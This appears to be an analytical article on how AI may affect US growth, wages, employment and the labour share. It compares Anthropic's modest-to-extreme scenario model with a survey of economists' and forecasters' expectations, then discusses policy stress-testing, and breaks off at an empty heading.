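When a firm automates a task, all its spending on that task moves from wages to capital, even if the switch saves little. Demand for capital therefore jumps. If companies can build data centres quickly, the price of using them barely changes and workers receive the gain from automation. If building is slow, the owners of existing data centres can charge more and keep part of that gain.

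The two sides have to add up. With 60 percent of income going to labour and 40 percent to capital,

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ TFP gain,

where the rental price is what a firm pays to use a unit of capital for a year. In the middle scenario, it rises by 4.6 percent. That absorbs 0.018 of the 0.029 gain and leaves 0.011 for workers, whose pay rises by a little under 2 percent. If the rental price had stayed the same, their pay would have risen by 5.5 percent.

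Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, meaning that a 1 percent increase in the rental price of capital leads to 3 percent more capital. This is half the long-run value they take from earlier research, but they acknowledge that saving at historical rates would provide less capital than this in five years. They justify their choice by arguing that much of the new capital will be computing equipment, which companies finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

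Other economists assume that capital is even easier to get. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a small country that can rent any amount of capital at a fixed world price, so domestic automation never makes capital more expensive. That assumption is reasonable for Denmark but less so for the United States, which is a quarter of the world economy. If other countries automate at the same time, the United States will also be competing with them for the same chips.

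### How displaced workers become unemployed

If wages adjusted at once and people could change occupation overnight, AI would cause no unemployment in this model. Korinek and colleagues add two delays, and simulate the job market month by month:

1. AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers. To keep all of them employed, their pay would have to fall.
2. Pay falls slowly. Each year it closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which firms would employ everyone.
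3. In the meantime firms want fewer workers at the going rate. They stop replacing people who leave, and lay off the rest of the surplus.
4. Demand for other workers, such as electricians and care assistants, grows. Employers there take time to advertise the new jobs, and former office workers are at a disadvantage in getting them.

Unemployment rises while cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations hire them. Government surveys of how people changed jobs between 2010 and 2019 imply that an unemployed office worker looking for non-cognitive work is only 17 percent as effective at finding it as someone whose background is in that kind of work. The modest scenario uses that figure. The other two lower it to 8 and 4 percent, because many people would be looking at once for jobs that may not exist yet. Nobody can estimate those lower values from data, since AI hasn't displaced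 enough workers.

### The three scenarios

The inputs and results below are for the start of 2030. Without AI, the economy would grow at 2 percent a year, the labour share would be 60 percent, and unemployment would be 3.8 percent overall and 2.9 percent among cognitive workers.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks affected (*m*) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
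| Adoption (*d*) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
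| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds about 0.7 percent to TFP by 2030, the same total that Acemoglu projects over ten years, in less than half the time. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent that the US reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom, but office workers' pay is no higher than it would otherwise have been. The labour share falls by nearly four percentage points, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

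In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30 percent of all work, or nearly half of cognitive work. Office workers earn 11.5 percent less in 2030 than they would have without AI. Their pay would otherwise have grown by about 6 percent from mid-2026, so it ends up about 6 percent below its mid-2026 level. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that in this scenario nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Everyone else does very well. An electrician, for example, earns a third more than without AI, because the economy needs more electricians and former software engineers are slow to retrain.

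Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 percent of the original one. Tabarrok (2026) highlights this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, but it holds only for the total. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount of money. Capital income rises by 81 percent. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI, and the economy's total gain is almost three times their loss.

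Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the country is on. In their scenarios, AI's share of work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 2, 4 or 7 percent at the start of 2028, so the inputs should differ visibly by then. Unemployment will be a much poorer guide, because it fell by half a point in the past year and rises by a total of only 0.8 points by 2030 in the substantial scenario.

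The evidence so far is mixed. If Americans already use AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours, AI has passed the 4 percent assumed for 2030 in the modest scenario. Some of the reviewers similarly criticized this scenario for understating what the data already show. But AI-assisted hours grew by about half in a little under two years, slightly slower than AI's share of work grows in the modest scenario. Neither comparison includes the work that agents do unattended.

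### What happens when the assumptions change

Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with other values for the supply of capital. The table gives the results for the extreme scenario.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 (main result) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited supply at a fixed price | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

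The same AI with the same adoption can therefore cut average pay by 9 percent or raise it by 30 percent, depending on how fast the economy adds capital. In the substantial scenario, the change in pay ranges from a fall of 1.6 percent to a rise of 5.6 percent. The labour share falls in every row, even where pay rises. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds higher pay alongside a lower labour share, using a different model.

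In these tests, the speed at which wages adjust affects cognitive workers more than any other assumption. If their wages could fall at once in the extreme scenario, their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, their pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues chose a speed in between and say that there is no agreed estimate. Their 17.9 percent unemployment figure is best quoted with the 11.5 percent pay cut, because a different speed would reduce one and increase the other.

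Workers fare worst relative to growth when AI replaces many people but saves little. Korinek and colleagues combine the capability, adoption and gain of the substantial scenario with the high automation, lack of new tasks and slow job search of the extreme one, and set the capital elasticity at 1. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the increase in GDP.

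### What Americans' expectations imply

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults about the inputs in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, whether AI would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

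The median answers are that AI will be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and that people will use it for 40 percent of what it can do. The median answers are also that AI will cut the time for a suitable task by about a third and work alone a little under half of the time, and that a displaced worker will need about eight months to find a new kind of job. Respondents disagree most about the time saved. About 30 percent expect no saving, even on a task that suits AI, while 49 percent expect AI to cut the time at least in half.

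Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain is between 3 and 19 percent. Anthropic's public page gives the typical respondent's GDP gain as 10 percent, probably because that figure comes from running the model once on the five median answers instead of taking the median of everyone's results.

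These are the model's outputs, and none of the respondents forecast GDP or unemployment. The inputs the survey didn't ask about, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, keep their values from the substantial scenario, which pulls the outputs towards that scenario's results.

The conversion from eight tasks to a share of the economy is the weakest step. Korinek and colleagues treat six tasks out of eight as 71 percent of cognitive work. In the survey, the median estimate from people in cognitive jobs was that AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours. That would put *m* at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, or the list of eight tasks may leave out the parts of a job that are hard for AI.

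### Narrow and general systems in the same model

The three scenarios change capability, adoption, automation and new tasks all at once, and none of them describes a narrow superhuman system or a general drop-in replacement. The figures below compare these two kinds of system. They were calculated separately using the model's exact solution and do not appear in the paper.

Both cases use σ = 0.5, a gain per task of 0.8 and a capital elasticity of 3. They also assume that people can change occupation freely, so nobody is unemployed and everyone earns the same wage. The narrow system is used in 60 percent of cognitive work, which is close to the paralegal's 25 well-scoped hours in a 40-hour week. It automates a quarter of that work and augments the rest, and one new task appears for every two it automates. The general system automates all cognitive work, and no new tasks appear.

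With σ at 0.5, the solution comes down to a few lines. Let *R* be the rental price of capital, *N* the number of people in non-cognitive jobs, *W* the wage and *Y* output, each as a multiple of its level without AI. Then

labour share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψ × *m* × *d* × (e^(−*a* ÷ 2) − ρ)] × √*R*,

*N* = 1 ÷ {1 − *m* × *d* × [1 − ρ × ψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−*a* ÷ 2)]},

*W* = (*N* × labour share ÷ 0.6)², and *Y* = *W* × 0.6 ÷ labour share.

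*R* is the value at which the demand for capital equals the supply, which is *R*³ times the original stock. *R* is 1.08 in the narrow case and 1.48 in the general case.

The two cases differ both in how much work AI covers and in how it does that work, so the table also includes the two combinations in between. All figures except the labour share are multiples of the level without AI.

| Case | Output | Average wage | Labour share | Capital stock |
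|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 60% of cognitive work, a quarter of it automated | 1.29 | 1.23 | 57% | 1.27 |
| All cognitive work, a quarter of it automated | 1.57 | 1.45 | 55% | 1.52 |
| 60% of cognitive work, all of it automated, no new tasks | 1.63 | 1.04 | 38% | 2.00 |
| General: all cognitive work automated, no new tasks | 2.44 | 0.84 | 21% | 3.26 |
| General, with unlimited capital at a fixed price | 4.11 | 2.39 | 35% | 6.70 |

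The narrow system raises output by 29 percent and the average wage by 23 percent. The general system makes output 2.44 times as large but cuts the average wage by 16 percent, because the labour share falls from 60 percent to 20.7 percent. The wage equals output per worker times the labour share, so it falls to 2.44 × 0.207 ÷ 0.6 = 0.84 of its former level.

The wage falls because everyone who did cognitive work has to do something else. In the general case, 2.7 times as many people work in non-cognitive jobs, which makes each worker's labour less valuable. A very large supply of cheap cognitive work could make up for this by increasing demand for their labour, in the way that more building designs create more work for builders. With a capital elasticity of 3, the economy doesn't add enough capital to provide that supply, and the rental price of capital rises by 48 percent. With unlimited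 capital at a fixed price, the supply is large enough and the wage rises 2.4-fold. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, too, the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. In this calculation, the wage is unchanged at a capital elasticity of about 3.7, not far above the value Korinek and colleagues chose.

Pay depends more on how AI does the work than on how much of the work it covers. If AI mostly augments people, extending it from 60 percent of cognitive work to all of it raises the average wage from 1.23 to 1.45 times its old level. The same extension lowers the wage from 1.04 to 0.84 times its old level if AI automates everything it covers. The narrow system's 23 percent wage gain therefore depends on the assumption that people stay involved in three quarters of the work it covers. A law firm whose AI reviews contracts better than any paralegal might well let it review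 them alone. If all firms automated the narrow system's work in this way, and no new tasks appeared, average pay would rise by only 4 percent.

Wages are also higher when AI is cheaper. A gain of 0.8 means that AI does the work for 45 percent of what a person costs. In the general case, the average wage would rise if AI cost less than 38 percent as much as a person, and would more than double if it cost a tenth as much. Wages fall most when a general system costs only slightly less than office workers, because it replaces them without making anything much cheaper.

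Neither case is a forecast for 2030. The general case needs 3.26 times as much capital as the economy would otherwise have. If the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, the extra capital is worth almost eight years of GDP, which no country could build by 2030. Capital would therefore be scarcer than the calculation assumes, and pay would fall further. The formulas also stop applying below an elasticity of about 2.4. At that point the wage has fallen by 30 percent, and people are cheap enough for firms to hire them back for some cognitive tasks. The general case also assumes that 62 percent of the workforce moves into other occupations without any unemployment. In the extreme scenario, which includes realistic delays, losing about a fifth of cognitive jobs would leave 18 percent of cognitive workers unemployed.

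A growth model from the research organisation RAND covers a longer period, 2025 to 2045, and similarly compares a "Tool World" of specialised systems that make people more productive with an "Agent World" of general systems that can replicate themselves. It suggests that embracing agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points, which over twenty years would roughly double output compared with the slower path. The general case here has a similar effect on output, but two decades is a more believable period for building the capital. RAND's tools are specialised, so its Tool World probably understates the effect of a narrow system that covers most well-scoped tasks.

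### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI automates no physical work, and the large pay rises it projects outside cognitive jobs depend on that assumption. This is reasonable through 2030 because robots can do few physical tasks at a competitive cost. The assumption could fail later, and former office workers would then have fewer jobs to move into.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce and does not account for whether people can afford to buy it. If a fifth of office workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and restaurants and shops would lay off staff, so the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment could be too low. Governments and central banks would probably try to support spending, and building data centres adds to demand,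 but the model leaves these out too.

**Differences between workers.** In the model, everyone in the same group of occupations earns the same wage, and an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, mostly when they changed occupation. The average wage also hides differences within cognitive work, since a senior partner may gain from the same software that replaces a paralegal. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

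**The model doesn't simulate AI speeding up AI research.** Research funding follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, the growth of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, and the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, but new ideas in the model don't improve AI. The model instead assumes AI's improvement through the values of *m* and *a*, so it can't show whether that improvement would happen. More than one reviewer thought the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

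The model leaves out the link between growth and interest rates. When people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and lenders demand a higher return. This effect could be strong at 15 percent growth. Korinek and colleagues plan to include it in a later version and say it could raise the return to capital substantially. In the model, a higher return to capital would leave less for wages.

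## What economists and forecasters expect at each capability level

Anthropic's model calculates growth and wages from assumptions about adoption and automation. Karger and colleagues left adoption and automation to their respondents' judgement. They described what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and asked what would happen to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

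The economists surveyed do not represent their profession as a whole. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who responded were also younger and more European than those on the invitation list. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, which made little difference to most results.

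### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs partly autonomous laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software | Half of jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelancer |
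| Other office work | Assists people | Manages complex business roles | Outperforms paralegals and clerks, and runs a company like a competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This adds a cost condition that the Threshold 2030 descriptions left out. The scenarios don't specify adoption, and the instructions included a reminder to respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could delay its use.

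The slow scenario falls short of a narrow superhuman system. Its software condition was already within reach when the survey closed, since METR had measured the best model's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours. However, METR's tests do not apply the rule about cost and reliability. The moderate scenario lies between the narrow superhuman system and the general drop-in replacement, because AI that manages a complex business role must do a good deal of task integration. The rapid scenario includes both a general drop-in replacement and very good robots.

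No scenario describes AI that can do all office work while robots lag behind, though current evidence points that way. Respondents had to choose the best overall match, so someone who expected this outcome could reasonably have chosen the moderate scenario. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenarios most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The 14 percent may therefore understate the chance economists would give a general replacement for cognitive labour alone.

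Economists' answers also varied widely around the average. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from about 7 to 20 percent. For the slow scenario, the middle half ran from 17 to 60 percent. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar average probabilities, with 13 percent among superforecasters, 16 percent among AI experts and 18 percent among the public.

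### The forecasts for 2030 and 2050

The table gives economists' median answers. An overall forecast takes in all three scenarios, while a rapid forecast assumes the rapid one.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth a year, five-year average | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
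| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share, businesses outside farming | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The growth forecasts fit together. Economists expected 2.0 percent growth in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one, so weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives

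0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent,

which matches the overall forecast. Like the participants at Threshold 2030, these economists expected much better AI and an economy close to its trend.

The survey's best-known growth figure, "around 4 percent" with rapid progress, is the median forecast for 2050 among economists and AI experts together. Economists alone forecast 3.5 percent, and AI experts forecast 5.3 percent.

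The headline figure of 10 million lost jobs comes from the economists' forecasts of labour force participation. They expected participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent after slow progress and 55.0 percent after rapid progress. Multiplying the difference by 270 million adults gives about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down to 10 million. Most of these people would have left the labour force, so an unemployment rate of 6 percent would include few of them.

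Economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the future in general. Their typical 80 percent range for 2050 was 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. Their pooled distributions gave about a one in seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45 percent by 2050.

In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, economists expected business and analytical work to keep its share of the labour force, at 20 to 21 percent, while skilled trades and industrial work fell from 13 to 8 percent by 2050. In Anthropic's scenarios, by contrast, office jobs shrink and physical jobs grow. Much of the difference comes from robots, which the survey's scenario includes and Anthropic's model doesn't. The survey also classified workers by industry, so an accountant at a car maker counts as an industrial worker. Superforecasters expected business and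 analytical work to shrink to 16 percent, and AI experts expected it to shrink to 18 percent.

### Why economists expect modest growth

The most common explanation for modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. In the rapid scenario, some thought that large numbers of people leaving work, social unrest or a catastrophe caused by AI could reduce GDP. Karger and colleagues report that several economists also doubted a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because none has done so before.

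The comparison with electricity is more convincing for the slow and moderate scenarios than for the rapid one, because in the rapid scenario firms could use drop-in replacements for workers without reorganising first. Arguments about power plants and chips apply more strongly to the rapid scenario, because it would need more computing power.

Economists expected rapid AI progress to increase its use at work. Their median forecast was that workers would use generative AI in 24 percent of work hours by the start of 2030 if progress was rapid, compared with 10 percent overall. The latest survey figure is 6.3 percent. By 2050, they expected 62 percent after rapid progress. Slow adoption can therefore explain a low growth forecast for 2030 much better than it can explain a forecast of 3.5 percent growth in 2050.

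### Where the forecasts differ

Two economists who disagree about growth may disagree about how good AI will be, or about what good AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean). They also separated disagreement between economists from the uncertainty each one reported. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios here because they had asked for full ranges only for the overall and rapid forecasts.

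To illustrate the method, suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5 percent with rapid AI and 2.5 percent without it. Both put a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around each forecast. They differ only in the probability they give rapid AI, which is 5 percent for one and 25 percent for the other.

If *p* is the chance of rapid AI and *g* is the growth it adds, the variance has three parts here:

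- Uncertainty about growth within a scenario is 1.5² = 2.25.
- Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*) × *g*², or 0.1175.
- Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI is the variance of *p* times *g*², or 0.01.

The table converts these to shares and sets them beside the survey's results for economists' growth forecasts to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Example | Survey |
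|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last two rows of the survey column add up to the 5 percent of total variance that lies between scenarios. Most of the total variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4 percent, and about 98 percent of that disagreement is about growth within a scenario. If these economists all agreed on the probability of rapid AI, their growth forecasts would still differ almost as much.

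Economists may still disagree about AI's capabilities. One of the two in the example thinks rapid AI is five times as likely as the other does, but this disagreement makes up only 0.4 percent of the variance because both think rapid AI would add just one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts are 2.55 and 2.75 percent. If both expected 15 percent growth with rapid AI, the same disagreement would give overall forecasts of 3.1 and 5.6 percent and make up 7 percent of the variance. The survey's low figure therefore depends on economists' belief that even very capable AI would change growth only a little.

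Combining the slow and moderate scenarios probably hides only a little disagreement about capability. Economists differed widely on how likely the slow scenario was, but they expected growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate one. We roughly estimate that this hidden disagreement accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance.

A more serious problem is that respondents may have imagined different AI within the same scenario. The rapid scenario could cover anything from AI slightly better than most people to AI vastly better than everyone. If one economist pictured the lower end and another the upper end, the method would record their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios in much the same way.

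Disagreement within scenarios accounts for more of the variance in longer-term forecasts. Among economists, it makes up 12 percent of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2030 and 40 percent for 2050. Among AI experts, the 2050 share is 62 percent.

### Cunningham's view of the disagreement

The economist Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters largely agree about the economics but differ over how quickly AI will improve.

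Published forecasts give this view some support. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds estimates of AI's addition to annual growth from 0.1 to 30 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. In Cunningham's list, the lowest figures come from calculations in which AI makes a limited set of tasks somewhat cheaper. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and the 30 percent from Epoch AI's GATE model come from models in which AI eventually does everything.

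The low estimates are also not fully independent of one another. An International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe and a Penn Wharton estimate for the United States both use Acemoglu's assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, so agreement among the low estimates may reflect this shared assumption.

Cunningham and Karger and colleagues can both be right, because they compare different things. Cunningham compares published forecasts, which range from models of today's AI to models of full automation. Karger and colleagues gave all respondents the same three descriptions of AI and found that most economists expected modest effects even from the most capable. But the difference between an economist's forecast of 3.5 percent growth in 2050 after rapid progress and a model's 18 percent from full automation does reflect a disagreement about economics.

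They may also have answered without fully accepting the premise. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) describes working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Cunningham now thinks this might happen, and that "things would go bananas" if it did. An economist who reads the rapid scenario but pictures a better chatbot would forecast modest growth, and the variance method would attribute that forecast to the economist's views about economics. If most respondents did the same, their written explanations would still look consistent. The survey form also displayed past data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest this may have kept forecasts close to historical rates.

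This seems to be only part of the explanation. AI experts should find the rapid scenario easier to imagine, and they did forecast higher growth than economists, at 3.7 percent for 2030 and 5.3 percent for 2050. But their forecasts are still much closer to the economists' than to 18 percent.

### Growth of 3.3 or 15.4 percent

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year before 2030. Economists forecast growth of 3.3 percent under a rapid-progress scenario, even though that scenario describes more capable AI than Anthropic's does. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the figures measure and what each exercise holds fixed.

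| | Rapid scenario in the survey | Anthropic's extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | AI surpasses people at most tasks | AI can affect 80% of it |
| Physical work | Robots can help in any home or factory | Unaffected |
| Adoption | Left to the respondent | 60% of possible uses |
| Automation | Left to the respondent | AI works alone in 90% of uses |
| Cost | No more than a person's | 45% of a person's |
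| When AI has these abilities | By the end of 2030 | By the start of 2030 |
| Growth figure | Average from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 | Final year only |

The difference in the growth figures is the easiest to correct. GDP at the start of 2030 is 32.4 percent higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. With underlying growth of 2 percent a year, the five-year average is

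1.02 × 1.324^(1 ÷ 5) − 1 = 7.9 percent.

The same calculation gives 3.6 percent for Anthropic's substantial scenario and 2.3 percent for its modest one. Economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent is slightly above the modest scenario, and their forecast of 3.3 percent under rapid progress is slightly below the substantial one. They expected rapid progress to reduce the labour share by about 3.5 points by 2030, which is also slightly less than the 3.9 points in the substantial scenario. The reduction in the extreme scenario is almost 15 points.

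An average can also hide a late acceleration. An economist who expected growth to stay at the recent 2.4 percent for four years and then reach 7 percent in 2029 would still give 3.3 percent as the average.

The survey's figure is even harder to interpret because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast covers a period that ends at the start of that year. An economist could expect drop-in replacements to arrive in mid-2030 and transform the economy at once, and still forecast ordinary growth for that period. The 3.3 percent forecast is therefore weak evidence of how fast the economy would grow once firms were using such systems.

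That leaves a gap of 4.6 points between 3.3 and 7.9 percent, and adoption may explain less of it than economists' own comments suggest. They expected people to use AI in 24 percent of work hours with rapid progress, while AI takes part in 30 percent of work in the extreme scenario. The larger difference seems to be in how much each use saves. Economists expected rapid progress to raise TFP growth to 2.0 percent a year, about one point above the recent rate, which adds up to 5 percent over five years. Putting this into Korinek and colleagues' approximation gives

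0.05 = 0.6 × 0.24 × *a*, so *a* = 0.35.

That is close to the 0.30 implied by workers' reports of time saved with current AI, and far below the 0.8 in the extreme scenario. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and leaves out work that AI does unattended, but including that work would make the implied saving per use smaller. The survey's cost rule may partly explain the low figure, because AI that costs as much as a person meets the rule but saves an employer nothing. The extreme scenario assumes that AI costs less than half as much as a person.

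Economists also expected fewer people to work. A fall in participation from 62.6 to 59.3 percent would shrink the labour force by about 5 percent relative to the adult population. If labour accounts for 60 percent of income, this would reduce annual growth by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

Timing can't explain the 2050 forecast, because by then AI would have had the abilities in the rapid scenario for almost twenty years. Economists' median growth forecast was still only 3.5 percent, and they typically gave growth a one in ten chance of exceeding 7 percent. But this question covers only 2045 to 2049. If AI raised output 2.6-fold between 2030 and 2045, as in the earlier example of a narrow superhuman system with free movement of workers, it would add 6.6 points a year to growth, all of it between the periods the two questions cover. Karger and colleagues estimate that GDP in 2050 would be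 25 percent higher with rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but they assume that growth moves in a straight line between the two periods, which rules out such a boom.

The survey is most useful as evidence of how much change economists expect before 2030, and its low figures are reasonable for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence against rapid growth afterwards. To keep their figure, economists would have to reject at least one of the assumptions behind Anthropic's 15.4 percent: high adoption, large savings, or the rapid construction of new capital. Anthropic's economists give this extreme scenario no probability, so it isn't a rival forecast.

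### How views on timing have changed

A second survey suggests that in early 2026 experts began to expect faster progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys its members monthly, asked them a shorter version of the questions between February 9 and March 2. Karger and colleagues compare the median probabilities for the rapid scenario.

| Group | Main survey, October 2025 to February 2026 | Panel, February to March 2026 |
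|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

Economists on the panel also gave the slow scenario 25 percent, compared with 40 percent in the main survey before weighting. The panel has different members, so some of the difference may reflect who answered. The two surveys overlapped by about three weeks.

Economists on the panel thought rapid AI was twice as likely, but their median forecast of growth to 2030 was the same 2.5 percent. That fits the variance results. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten points adds a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. Shorter timelines will change these economists' forecasts very little unless the economists also revise their estimates of how rapid AI would affect growth.

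Some economists seem more worried than before. Ben Casselman wrote in the New York Times that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but were starting to take seriously that it soon could (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In July, Acemoglu signed a statement that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson helped organise (Fortune, 2026), although Brynjolfsson had earlier been puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections. Brynjolfsson said in the statement that AI's capabilities were advancing far faster than people's understanding of their economic implications, which economists can agree on while still disagreeing about growth.

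People who expect AI to transform the economy also disagree about when it will happen. Ege Erdil co-wrote the case for explosive growth and helped build the GATE model, which can produce 30 percent growth within a decade, but has said that this is not a personal prediction. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

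The panel's economists also gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, though Erdil's condition is more demanding and has an earlier deadline. Full automation includes physical work, so a median of 2040 for it is compatible with great disruption by 2030.

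## How the scenarios are used to test policies

Governments have to set budgets for training, benefits and taxes before they know which scenario will come closest to the truth. GO-Science advises British departments to stress-test their policies, which means asking how a policy would perform in each scenario and how they would have to adapt it. A test can go like this:

1. State what the policy should achieve, in terms that someone can measure.
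2. Work out what happens in one scenario without the policy.
3. Add the policy, and check whether it reaches its goal and who pays for it.
4. Do the same for the other scenarios and note where the policy fails.
5. Adapt the policy, or prepare a replacement for the scenarios where it fails, and test again.

GO-Science kept new British policies out of its scenarios because of step 2. If a scenario already included a retraining programme, officials testing that programme would count its effects twice.

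*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the International Monetary Fund held in December 2025 for about 50 staff and outside experts. Participants first worked through slow and fast adoption of the same AI with no change in policy, and only then discussed responses. They concluded that AI could reduce revenue from taxes on pay while raising spending on benefits. Officials who tested only the benefits would miss the possible fall in revenue.

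### Retraining in a narrow and a general scenario

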